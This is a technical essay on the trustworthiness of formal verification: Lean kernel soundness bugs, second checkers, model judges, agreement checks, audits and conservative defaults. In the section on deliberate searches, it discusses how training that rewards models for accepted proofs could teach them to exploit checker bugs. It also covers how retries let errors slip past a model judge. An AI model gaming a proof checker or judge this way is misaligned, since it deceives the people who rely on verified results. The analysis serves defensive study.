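A perfect translation can still carry over a mistake in the original. One of the TLA+ descriptions was of a protocol in which computers elect a leader, and a model proved the theorem that there are never two leaders in the same term. The proof relied on a mistake in the description, which requires two incompatible changes to the list of messages. As a result, no computer in a group of two or more can ever become a candidate, so there is never an election and there are never two leaders. The description also came with a second property, that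 some computer eventually becomes leader. That property is false with three or more computers, so an attempt to prove it would have run into the mistake.

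## Independent checkers, and how they can fail together

The programs that check proofs can contain errors too, so they are part of the trusted base. If Lean's kernel has an error, it may accept a proof of a false theorem even when nothing is wrong with the statement, axioms or definitions. One accepted proof of "false" could be used to prove every other theorem.

Carneiro, Song and colleagues (2023) discuss two claims that Lean's users rely on: that its logic is free of contradictions, and that its kernel accepts only proofs valid in that logic. Mario Carneiro, whose thesis describes the logic, was more worried about the kernel, because trivial mistakes are easy to make in a big program.

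The two main ways to reduce this risk are to have a solver write a certificate for a much smaller program to check, or to run several checkers that different people wrote separately.

### Certificates for solvers' answers

Many verifiers pass their hardest questions to a solver. A SAT solver takes a formula whose variables are true or false and looks for values that make the formula true. An SMT solver also handles numbers, arrays and other kinds of data.

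If a proposed loop bound is too low, the solver returns a run that exceeds it, such as n = 1000 for the doubling loop, which anyone can confirm by executing it. But if the solver returns "no", meaning that no run exceeds the bound, there is no run to check. A wrong "no" would make the model checker accept a bound that is too low, so a "no" needs a certificate.

SAT solvers can write such a certificate as a list of steps. Suppose a formula requires all four of these conditions:

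- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
- not a or not b

No values of a and b satisfy all four, and a certificate can show this in two steps:

1. *a must be true.* If a were false, "a or b" would make b true, and "a or not b" would make b false.
2. *The conditions contradict each other.* With a true, "not a or b" makes b true, and "not a or not b" makes b false.

A solver may explore millions of dead ends before it finds the right steps. The checker only has to follow the simple consequences of those steps, so it can be small enough for people to prove it correct. For years, the organisers of the annual SAT Competition have required solvers to back up claims that a formula has no solution with proofs that a checker can verify.

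The certificates can be enormous. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) used a SAT solver to show that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 with two colours leaves some a, b and c of the same colour with a² + b² = c². A separate program checked the proof, which took up almost 200 terabytes.

SMT certificates are harder to standardise because each kind of data needs its own rules. When the reasoning is simple arithmetic, nearly every result can have a certificate, as with Dall'Olio's cost bounds. Some SMT solvers can produce detailed proofs for other kinds of data. But Dafny and Verus normally use the solver Z3 and accept its answers without checking them, so Z3 is part of their trusted base.

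A certificate also covers only the formula. If the verifier translated the program wrongly, the checker can confirm a correct result about a formula that doesn't match the program, as happened with the static variables in Dall'Olio's plugin.

### Witnesses that verifiers exchange

A second verifier can catch translation errors because it reads the original program. The first verifier can make this check easier by writing a witness, which describes a path to the error if it found a bug, or lists the loop invariants it used if it proved the program correct. For the loop that adds 2 to s, these invariants could be s = 2i and i ≤ n. The second verifier, acting as a validator, then checks them like any other proposed invariants.

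Unlike a certificate, a witness leaves out the detailed reasoning. The validator has to find that reasoning itself, usually with its own solver, and may run out of time. In Wei and colleagues' work, UAutomizer confirmed 39% to 82% of model-written invariants, which gives a rough idea of how often such checks succeed, although a verifier's own invariants might be confirmed more often.

If a witness contains only the trivial invariant "true", a strong validator may find the missing invariants itself and confirm the result. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but it doesn't show that the first verifier had a valid proof. If the verifier and the validator both use Z3, or the same software for reading C, a single error there can make both wrong.

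### How much a second checker adds

Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept a bad proof only once in a million. Now suppose that a share c of each checker's errors is common to both. If p is the chance that one checker accepts a bad proof, then

P(both accept) ≈ c · p + ((1 − c) · p)².

With p = 1/1,000, this gives:

| Share of errors in common | Bad proofs that both accept |
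|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

If the two checkers share just 1% of their errors, the risk is 11 times as high as with independent errors. A third checker that shares those errors lowers the risk only slightly, to about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in a billion if all three were independent.

Programmers who work separately make some of the same errors. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs.

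Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce, and eight versions failed together on two of these. Some inputs were harder than others, and different people made mistakes on the same ones. A second version would still have exposed most of the failures, but far fewer than multiplying the failure rates would suggest.

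### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's official kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it.

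The disproof was invalid. The forum user skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes long extracts from the Lean developers' account, which gives this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About July 21 | Nanoda receives a fix for an error that Jeremy Chen reported |
| July 25 | Kumar publishes the false disproof |
| July 28 | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a short proof of "false" and reports the error in Lean's kernel |
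| One hour later | Lean's developers push a fix |

The two errors were unrelated. Lean's kernel skipped a check on certain data types that contain other data types. Nanoda made that check but missed a different one, and the false proof used both gaps. Comparator offered no protection because it relied on the same faulty kernel. Lean (2026) released a corrected version on July 28 and advised anyone who checks potentially malicious proofs to update nanoda as well.

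Another checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the official kernel because its code for these data types is a port of the official code. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says it is not really an independent implementation.

Kumar believes the two errors were found so close together by coincidence, but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that models had recently become strong enough to find such errors. If the model had seen the report, or if Breitner is right, the two discoveries were not independent, though the errors themselves could be.

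### What a deliberate search changes

The one-in-a-million figure applies to accidents, because it assumes that a bad proof gets past each checker by independent chance. Someone looking for errors needs only one in each checker and a way to combine them. If finding a usable error takes 100 hours per checker, getting past two checkers takes about 200 hours, plus the time to combine the errors. An extra checker therefore multiplies the protection against accidents but may add only another 100 hours of work for an attacker.

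A search like this can happen without an attacker. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two formal-methods specialists, points out that AI companies are likely to reward models in training for proofs that Lean accepts. Such training also rewards a model for exploiting an error in Lean. After many millions of attempts, a model might find even a rare error, and the training would then make it more likely to use that error again.

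In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a false theorem in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. The search had different amounts of expert help for the two systems, so the result was only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was safer. A different model might also find errors that this one missed. On July 22, Lean fixed an error that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. It could be exploited only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator.

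The Collatz error followed less than a week later, and then several more. Lean's August 10 release notes list two errors that affected Comparator, one of them the Collatz error. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more routes to a proof of "false", which Lean's developers closed in a release on August 21. The table shows how nanoda did on all five:

| Fixed in 2026 | Error | Did nanoda catch it? |
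|---|---|---|
| July 28 | A missing check on nested data types | Yes, if it was up to date |
| August 10 | Failure to recognise some ways of writing the type of propositions | Yes |
| August 21 | Stored results of equality tests, which made an answer depend on earlier questions | Yes |
| August 21 | Failure to recognise a proposition whose type the kernel could not fully work out | No |
| August 21 | An overflowing memory counter | Yes, because nanoda doesn't use Lean's memory management |

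An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have stopped false proofs based on four of the five errors. This is good evidence that a second checker is worth running, although five errors are too few to estimate a rate. The remaining error is a mistake shared by two separately written programs, the kind Knight and Leveson found. According to Lean's notes on the August 21 release, lean4lean probably does not have this error, even though it derives from the official kernel. The history of a checker's code is therefore an imperfect guide to which errors it shares with another checker.

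The memory counter was outside the kernel's logic, and exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The same release stopped Lean from using older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because they can give wrong results in rare cases. A checker's trusted base therefore includes the software it runs on, and checkers that use the same library can fail together even if they share no other code.

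Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another error outside the kernel, in a function that extracts substrings. The security company found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's editor displayed its usual blue checkmarks next to a nonsensical few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

According to Lean's September release notes, the three routes OpenAI found need deliberately constructed input, so they don't affect people who check only their own ordinary code. They do matter for proofs from untrusted sources. A language model's proof counts as untrusted if nobody has read it, particularly if training rewarded the model for getting proofs accepted.

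### The Lean Kernel Arena

Lean Kernel Arena is a public website that runs many checkers on the same set of proofs. In late November 2026, it listed 36 checkers, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The tests included 150 valid proofs and 97 invalid ones. Another 30 were corner cases in which either answer was acceptable.

The ranking puts soundness first, sorting checkers by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by speed. A checker may also decline a test, for example because it does not support some feature, which corresponds to a verifier's "undecided" outcome. The site treats crashes and timeouts as declines too. Kiota, which Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes as written from scratch, declined two invalid proofs and three valid ones but made no wrong decisions.

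Eleven checkers, including the official kernel, gave the right answer on all 247 valid and invalid proofs. Nine others accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those nine accepted the same one, a test of the rules for nested data types. Some of the six are closely related, but two checkers written in different languages, vow-lean-kernel and nanoclo-fortran, also shared errors. The first accepted two invalid proofs, and the second accepted both of those and four others. If errors were random, the chance of this overlap would be about 0.3%. The figure only illustrates how errors cluster on difficult features, because the test suite is not a random sample of proofs and this is one of the more extreme pairs.

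The result also shows that testing a claim of soundness is useful. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker as sound by construction for everything it accepts.

Checkers may share errors because Lean's kernel has no complete written specification. In *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner, Hanson and colleagues (2026) discuss what a new checker should do in unclear cases, and Breitner notes that developers have little to go by except the official kernel's behaviour. In one such case, nanoda accepted a kind of declaration that the official kernel rejected. This could not lead to a false theorem, but Bailey made nanoda stricter to match the official kernel. However, if developers always treat that kernel as right, they may also copy its mistakes.

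By February 2026, when the site had only five checkers, writing the tests had already exposed faults in two outside checkers. Running a second checker also now takes little processor time. The official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while Nanoda takes 16 and the fastest checker takes about one.

### More testing or smaller kernels

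These events may show that open testing works. People published the errors, Lean's developers fixed the Collatz error within an hour of the report, and false proofs became tests for later versions. The number of known errors rose sharply in the summer of 2026, but that could easily be because stronger models were looking for them. A long period in which equally strong searches find no new errors would be better evidence of progress.

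Another reading is that kernels like Lean's contain too much code. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, responded to the Collatz case with *Why is it all in the kernel?* on the blog Machine Logic. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types such as lists and trees, and generates further rules for each new type. Isabelle and HOL Light, another proof assistant, construct such types outside the kernel from a few simpler principles. A mistake in that construction can make a definition fail, but it cannot create a false theorem. HOL Light's kernel is only about 500 lines long.

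A small kernel can make proofs by calculation much longer. Lean's larger kernel can evaluate recursive functions itself, whereas HOL Light has to justify each step of a calculation separately. A small kernel doesn't guarantee soundness either, and Paulson acknowledges that people have found soundness errors in Isabelle too. A small kernel also would not have prevented an error in memory management.

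The location of the errors supports Paulson's concern. The Collatz error was in the code for nested data types, and the exploits based on stored equality results also worked by corrupting the rules for a data type. Lean's developers responded partly by having the kernel check the rules it generates for each type instead of assuming they are right. This safeguard is sensible, but it makes the kernel larger.

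Other projects try to combine the benefits of both approaches. Breitner's lean-inductive-models translates Lean's data types into simpler forms, and it caught both exploits based on stored equality results. Carneiro and others are trying to prove in Lean that lean4lean is correct. Kumar co-wrote Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness. He used the false disproof to draw attention to a company built around Candle. A verified checker still depends on the hardware and on the specification in its correctness proof, but an ordinary programming mistake like the missing check in Lean's kernel would make that proof fail.

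People may still notice a false proof that every checker accepts. Max and Thomas, the two specialists who wrote the essay on Lean's soundness bugs, have bet $256 on whether experts would catch one quickly. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-written Lean proof passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers examine it, but nobody finds the flaw for at least 48 hours. Both expect more soundness errors. Thomas is betting that experts will find the flaw in time, because they can inspect a proof in many ways and exploits tend to leave unusual code behind. The Collatz disproof would not have won Max the bet, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the trick. Thomas worries more about an exploit buried in a very large proof.

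## Model judges, agreement and sampling: estimating reliability without a sound check

Proof checkers occasionally accept a false proof, but such errors are rare and developers can fix them. No comparable tool can decide whether a specification matches an English requirement. Developers can still ask a second model to judge the specification, compare several attempts, translate the specification back into English, measure the model's confidence or have people check a sample. These methods give evidence about how often artifacts are wrong but don't certify any of them.

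Each method can fail when the same error affects both the artifact and the check. Suppose again that people want `highest` to return the highest reading from the sensors that work, but a model's specification leaves out "that work".

| Method | What it measures | How the omission gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Second model as judge | Whether another reader notices a mismatch | The judge overlooks the same words |
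| Agreement among attempts | How consistently the model makes the same choices | Most attempts omit the words |
| Translation back into English | Whether the formal text keeps its meaning in translation | The English version omits them too, so the two match |
| Confidence | How strongly the model prefers its own output | The model is sure of its misreading |
| Human audit of a sample | How often reviewers find errors in the sample | The reviewers miss it, or the sample has no such case |

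### A model judging its own specifications

Verus-SpecGym measures a model judge directly. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge the 527 of its own specifications that compiled. For each one, it saw the problem, a few official tests and the specification. They then compared its verdicts with the results of the full test suite.

| | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge approved | 310 | 49 |
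| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |
| Total | 336 | 191 |

The judge approved 92.3% of the specifications that passed and 25.7% of those that failed, so its verdicts were much better than chance. Even so, 49 of the 359 specifications it approved (13.6%) were wrong. The true share is probably a little higher, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

Here the same model wrote and judged the specifications, so a single misreading could affect both steps. A different judge might help, but models also miss errors in work they didn't write. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision on Android driver warnings, it dismissed 27.5% to 45.0% of the confirmed bugs.

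A formal check on a model judge helps most when it covers the verdict that would be most dangerous if wrong. Yang and colleagues ask a model whether a specification accepts a wrong output. If the model answers yes, it has to prove this in Rocq. If it answers no, the system accepts the answer without proof, because proving a rejection can be harder. The proofs therefore keep good specifications from being wrongly flagged, but a mistaken "no" still lets a permissive specification through.

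### How many approved artifacts are wrong

A judge's false-acceptance rate doesn't tell users how far to trust an approved artifact. That also depends on how often the proposals are right in the first place. Let p be the share of proposals that are right and f the share of wrong ones that the judge approves. If the judge approves every right proposal, the share of approved artifacts that are wrong is

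(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

With f = 0.257, as in Verus-SpecGym, the results are:

| Share of proposals that are right | Share of approved artifacts that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 70% |

The same judge can therefore be useful on easy tasks and nearly useless on hard ones. In the experiment, p was 336/527, or 64%, and the formula gives 12.7%. The actual figure was slightly higher, at 13.6%, because the judge also rejected 26 good specifications.

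The table assumes that f stays the same as tasks get harder, which is probably optimistic, since mistakes in a difficult specification are harder to notice. The value of f is also uncertain, because a sample of 191 wrong specifications is compatible with anything from about 20% to 32%.

With a sound check, f is zero, so no approvals are wrong, whatever the value of p. This is why using a weaker model in RAINFALL only reduced the number of proofs. When a model is the judge, a weaker author also makes each approval less trustworthy.

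### Retrying until the judge approves

Many systems let a model try again after a rejection. Suppose that the task is beyond the model, so every attempt is wrong. If the judge approves each attempt with probability f, the chance that it approves at least one of k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 0.257, this chance is 26% for one attempt, 59% for three and 95% for ten. With ten attempts, the system would almost always return an answer, and it would always be wrong. With a sound check, the chance would stay at zero regardless of the number of attempts.

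The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the judge is equally likely to miss the error in each. In practice, a model often repeats a mistake, and a judge that has caught a mistake once will probably catch it again. In the extreme case, the judge always misses the error on 25.7% of the tasks and never misses it on the others. The system would then return a wrong answer on 25.7% of the tasks, whether it made one attempt or ten.

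Real systems probably fall in between. On many Verus-SpecGym tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex passed in one attempt and failed in another, so its mistakes vary. Feedback can make retries riskier than the formula suggests. A model that is told why the judge rejected its answer can fix only the errors the judge found, so retrying selects for errors that the judge misses.

### Agreement among several attempts

If a model formalizes the same requirement ten times, a solver can group the versions that are logically equivalent. Choosing the largest group seems sensible, but the majority can be wrong. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, give an example from Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a rule requires logging for every method of a web interface. Two of the groups were:

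- *Four versions:* if the interface has any methods, all of them have logging.
- *Three versions:* the interface has at least one method, and all of its methods have logging.

The two differ only when an interface has no methods configured. AWS treats an interface without any logging as a violation, so the larger group was unsafe.

Acar and Goldweber tried several ways of choosing a version of each of 64 security properties. For 44 of these, all the versions were equivalent. For the other 20, they deployed valid and invalid configurations on AWS to find out what each property allows.

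| How the system chose | Matched the reference | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Chose nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| A model picked the most consistent version | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| A model judged each version separately | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The entailment graph is their own method. A solver first orders the versions from strict to permissive. The search then starts with the strictest ones and considers moving from a version u to a more permissive version v. The cases that this step would add are

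v ∧ ¬u

In the logging example, these cases are the interfaces with no methods. The model only has to answer whether they still satisfy the rule. It answered no, so the search kept the stricter version. This narrow question seems much easier than judging a whole formula, since the same model made five unsafe choices when it judged each version separately.

Acar and Goldweber prove that the chosen version is safe if the model never wrongly approves a step. Their implementation also assumes that the strictest versions are strict enough to begin with. They had a solver check 30 steps that the model had approved. The solver confirmed 22, refuted 1 and could not decide 7. The refuted step did not affect any of the final choices.

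The published error rates cover only the 20 properties on which the versions disagreed, so they don't measure how often all ten versions contained the same mistake, which agreement can't detect. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the versions and judged the steps. When asked the same question five times, it gave the same answer every time in 86% of cases, but those answers could still be wrong.

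In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how well agreement separates right formalizations from wrong ones. They used 950 model-written formalizations, 260 of which differed in meaning from a reference but led the solver to the same answer. For example, a formula with a reversed "greater than" sign may still have a solution. The scores below are AUROC values, which give the chance that a randomly chosen right formalization scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

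| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The solver's answer alone | 0.500 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.863 |
| A judge trained for the task | 0.961 |

The first score follows from the design, because every wrong formalization in the test gave the expected answer. Agreement was clearly useful but less so than the trained judge, a model with 27 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues trained it on formalizations that the solver Z3 had compared with a reference. When judging, it receives only the problem and the formalization, and its score for each formalization is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The text of some test problems had also appeared in the training data, but the judge still achieved 0.955 on the test when those problems were excluded.

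The trained judge learns whatever the references contain, so if a reference omits "that work", the judge learns to approve the omission. A high AUROC doesn't determine the false-acceptance rate, which depends on the score required for approval. Raising that threshold lets fewer wrong artifacts through but rejects more good ones.

Agreement is stronger evidence if the versions come from different kinds of sources. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a check that compares a model's formula with readings derived by a rule-based grammar of English. The grammar and a language model are unlikely to drop a phrase for the same reason. But a match shows only that the formula fits one possible reading of the sentence. "Every sensor reports to a controller" could mean one shared controller or a separate one for each sensor, and the check could certify either.

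Two artifacts can also agree because one influenced the other, as with the misled specifications that Wang, Chen and colleagues found.

### Translating back into English

A specification in English is easier to compare with a requirement than a formula is. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate the comparison in four steps:

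1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula back into English, without seeing the original rule.
3. The model translates that English text into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

Only the first step uses the original rule. If the model leaves out "that work" there, the second step correctly produces "return the highest of all the readings", and the third step turns this into the same wrong formula. The solver then confirms that the formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such an omission.

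Passing can still be evidence of a good translation, perhaps because ambiguous or complicated rules tend to cause errors at every step. Amrollahi and colleagues tested 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law with two models. Initially, 45–67% of the formulas passed, and after repairs 79–95% did. A small language model then compared the original rules with their back-translations. It found a contradiction or no clear relation for about 16% of the rules that had passed and 29% of those that had failed.

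That comparison is unreliable on legal text, so one of the researchers also judged 25 formulas without knowing which had passed. One of the 14 that had passed had a detail wrong, as did 3 of the 11 that had failed. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in five. The other 8 formulas that failed were right, so most of the failures were false alarms.

Singh and colleagues also ran a harder test, using only formulas for which the solver gave the expected answer. On it, back-translation had an AUROC of 0.578, while the trained approach that did best in their other test had an AUROC of 0.950.

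The repair stage also shows how sensitive a model judge can be to its instructions. When a rule failed, a model had to decide which of three translation steps had gone wrong. GPT-5.2 blamed the first step in 84% of the traffic cases when told to check the steps in order, but in only 9% of the same cases when told to consider all three together.

The check is stronger if someone who knows the requirement reads the back-translation, because they can compare it with the intended meaning. They might notice that "all the readings" includes those from broken sensors. The translating model should not see the requirement, since it might restore the missing words and describe the intended formula instead of the one it was given.

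### Confidence

Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. These probabilities might show when a model is unsure. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues tested this in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (2025), using formulas that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for four sets of reasoning questions. Three measures based on token probabilities predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.70, so they were weak predictors at best.

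Ganguly and colleagues also measured how much the structure of a model's formulas varied between attempts. For each type of expression, they counted how often the model built it in each possible way and calculated the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of cases in which the model chose option i. If it always chooses the same option, H is 0. If it chooses two options equally often, H is 1. On a set of logic puzzles, an average of these values predicted errors by o3-mini with an AUROC of 0.93 but errors by Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite with only 0.54. A confidence measure therefore has to be tested on the model and task for which people want to use it.

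A combination of many measures did better, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.99. Declining to answer the most uncertain questions reduced the error rate by 14% to 100%, depending on the model and task. These models are now old. The study also counted a formula as right whenever the solver's answer was right, so it would have accepted many of the deceptive formulas in the test by Singh and colleagues.

Better measures would still miss a confident misreading. If a model always leaves out the case of a broken sensor, its specifications may hardly vary, and its stated confidence may also be very high.

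### What a clean audit shows

People can check a random sample of the artifacts that a system has accepted. If a share m of them are wrong and reviewers recognise every error, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − m)^n, as with random tests of a specification. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on m after a clean audit:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is roughly 3/n for larger samples.

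| Cases checked without finding an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The same calculation applies to the rate of missed bugs if the sample consists of real bugs. EVIDENT missed none of 40 bugs, but even if that narrow set were a random sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 11%.

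A small clean audit should not be taken as proof of safety. After the entailment graph made 20 safe choices in such an audit, Acar and Goldweber tried it on 152 more statements on which the versions disagreed. A model flagged 13 of the choices as suspicious, and they inspected those by hand. In 10 cases, none of the available versions was strict enough, so the system should have chosen nothing. In the other 3, about 2% of the 152, the model had missed the problem and the choice was unsafe. That rate is well below the 14% that was still possible after the clean audit. The second test was also harder, because the model received no background information about the statements.

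The true number of unsafe choices could be higher than three, because nobody inspected the choices that the model had not flagged. The same model had helped make those choices. Checking flagged cases is an efficient way to find errors, but only a random sample of everything accepted can give an upper limit on how many remain.

Reviewers also miss errors. If they recognise only half of them, the limit after 40 clean cases rises from 7% to about 14%. Organisers can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by secretly adding artifacts known to be wrong. An audit also provides little evidence about a new model or a new kind of task, so its result can become outdated quickly.

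### Grading evidence instead of certifying it

Some questions, such as whether an outside library is safe, have no formal answer to sample or compare. Mitchell and Wang's *Agentic Interpretation* framework divides such a question into smaller claims and grades the evidence for and against each claim separately, as none, weak or strong.

Their example is a program that reads a payment request, checks its signature and transfers money. Two libraries do the reading and the signature check, and their source code is unavailable. The model has to judge whether unsafe data could reach the transfer. In simplified form, the analysis goes like this:

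| Claim | What the model finds | Support | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading library is safe | Its documentation describes normal error handling | Weak | None |
| The transfer code checks its data | The source code contains no such checks | None | Strong |
| The parts are safe together | The libraries might still provide the missing protection | None | Weak |
| The reading library is safe (second look) | An advisory reports a flaw that the transfer code would not catch | Weak | Strong |
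| The parts are safe together (second look) | No part provides the missing protection | None | Strong |

The first search for advisories was too broad to find the flaw. Given the information that the transfer code had no checks, the model then searched for that specific weakness. The grades also let a reviewer see where the model found evidence on both sides. The reading library, for example, ends with weak support and strong refutation.

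A strong claim by a model should not count as much as a fact that someone has verified. Mitchell and Wang therefore propose five levels of trust:

- *Model:* the model's own opinion.
- *Located:* a specific document or other record.
- *Applicable:* evidence that fits the version or code in question.
- *Corroborated:* agreement among independent sources.
- *Checked:* confirmation by source code, a tool or a person.

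The framework keeps a separate grade for each level. Otherwise, a strong opinion and a weak but checked fact could combine into evidence that looks both strong and checked.

Mitchell and Wang prove that the process stops if the number of claims is limited and every call to the model finishes. In the basic version, grades can only rise. Each claim has two grades, and each grade can rise at most twice, so the seven claims in the full example allow at most 28 changes. The proof doesn't show that the grades are right. The order in which the model examines the claims can affect the result, and a misread advisory keeps affecting it because grades never fall. Mitchell and Wang outline versions that allow corrections, but these need extra limits to ensure they stop.

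The libraries and the advisory in the example are invented. Mitchell and Wang had not yet built or tested the system, so its error rate is unknown. They state that it can show a model's misjudgements but cannot correct them. Even the "corroborated" level depends on judging which sources are independent, because two security websites may have copied the same mistaken report.

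## What to do when an artifact cannot be validated

A system needs a default for artifacts that remain unconfirmed after every available check. For most artifacts, only errors in one direction can hide a fault, so the default should err in the other direction. For example, if nobody has proved a loop bound, the system should assume the loop could run forever.

| What is missing | Cautious default | Cost |
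|---|---|---|
| A proved loop bound | Give no running time, or mark the estimate as unsound | One such loop leaves the whole program without a time limit |
| Proof that the loop ends within the unrolling limit | Claim safety only up to that number of iterations | Later iterations may contain errors |
| Proof of an invariant or hint | Drop it | The main proof may fail |
| A confirmed precondition or input range | Allow every value of the type | False alarms about inputs that never occur |
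| The code or verified contract of a called function | Let it return any value of its type and change any memory it can reach | False alarms about results it never gives |
| A validated reason to dismiss a warning | Keep the warning | Somebody has to review it |
| A definite answer from the verifier | Report "unknown" | A correct program may stay unapproved |
| Confirmation that the specification matches the requirement | Report "meets this specification" instead of "correct" | Somebody has to compare the two |

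A specification has no useful conservative default. The strictest postcondition rejects every result, so it would block correct programs along with faulty ones. The only way to be cautious is to limit the claims made in the system's output.

*LLTA* describes an analyser that marks its running-time estimate as unsound if it cannot prove that the estimate is high enough. If it cannot limit the number of loop iterations at all, it reports that it computed no bound. Dall'Olio's plugin is stricter and stops the compilation when it finds no bound. This can block many programs, since the plugin found no bound for 78 of the 220 benchmark loops, but it can also expose a real problem. One of Dall'Olio's test programs has a busy-wait loop, which does nothing until a device responds. Nothing in the code limits the wait, so the plugin is right to reject the program.

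### Functions whose code is missing

Tools don't always use the cautious default for missing functions. CBMC, a model checker for C, lets such a function return any value of its type and prints a warning, but it also assumes that the function has no side effects. *Proof assumptions*, a CBMC training page, calls this a serious assumption because almost no C functions behave that way.

Suppose the temperature readings are between 0 and 120, and the program calls `calibrate(a, n)` before using the highest reading as an index into a 121-entry table. The real `calibrate` adds up to 5 degrees to each reading. If the code for `calibrate` is missing, CBMC treats the call as leaving the readings unchanged and reports that the lookup is safe, although the real program can read past the end of the table.

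DOKK's *goto-instrument*, the manual page of a companion tool, lists other ways to treat a missing function:

- *Fail:* any run that reaches the call counts as an error. This is safe, but nothing after the call can pass.
- *Overwrite:* the function can also put arbitrary values into chosen parameters and global variables. This is safe if the choice includes everything the real function can change.
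- *Cut off:* the analysis drops every run that reaches the call. All the code that only those runs reach then passes vacuously.

Frama-C generates a contract for a function without code. Marche (2010), in *Verifications of calls to unannotated functions*, warned Frama-C users that nothing guarantees this contract is correct.

### Checking an assumption while the program runs

A program can test some assumptions itself. The bound of 7 for `highest` depends on there being at most eight sensors, so the caller can check this first:

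```c
if (n >= 1 && n <= 8)
    t = highest(a, n);
else
    report_sensor_error();
```

A verifier can now prove the bound for this call without trusting anyone's claim about the device. On the version with twelve sensors, the program reports an error instead of running longer than planned. The test adds two comparisons per call and an error that the rest of the program has to handle. Some preconditions can't be tested this way. A C pointer doesn't record how much memory it points to, so ordinary code cannot check that all n readings are readable.

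A loop bound can become a counter with a limit. Here is the doubling loop with the wrong bound of 9:

```c
int c = 1, k = 0;
while (c < n && k < 9) {
    c = c * 2;
    k = k + 1;
}
if (c < n) use_fallback();
```

With n = 1000, the loop now stops after nine iterations, when c is 512. The wrong bound leaves the calculation unfinished instead of causing a missed deadline. An analyser must still include the case where c is 512 and n is 1000 after the loop, but that state now really occurs, so any alarm about it is worth reading.

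Linux puts such limits on loops in eBPF programs, small programs that users load into the kernel. Before the kernel runs one, its verifier has to establish that the program ends. According to eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF*, the verifier allowed no loops before Linux 5.3. It now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but it may reject one that scans a network packet, whose length can be any 16-bit number. Limiting the scan to 100 bytes solves this, although the program then ignores the rest of a longer packet. For longer loops, a helper function runs the loop for at most 2^23 iterations, about 8 million, so the verifier doesn't have to follow each one.

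Any fixed limit can also stop a loop that is working properly. In a proposed kernel change, Dwivedi (2025) replaced a limit of about 8 million iterations with a time limit, because loops that wait for another part of the system could run out of iterations too early. In tests, the old limit stopped an empty loop after 3 milliseconds and the new one after 250. The time checks slowed each iteration only slightly, from 0.36 to 0.42 nanoseconds. But neither limit caps the running time of the whole program, because both apply to each function call separately.

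### Monitors and safe routines

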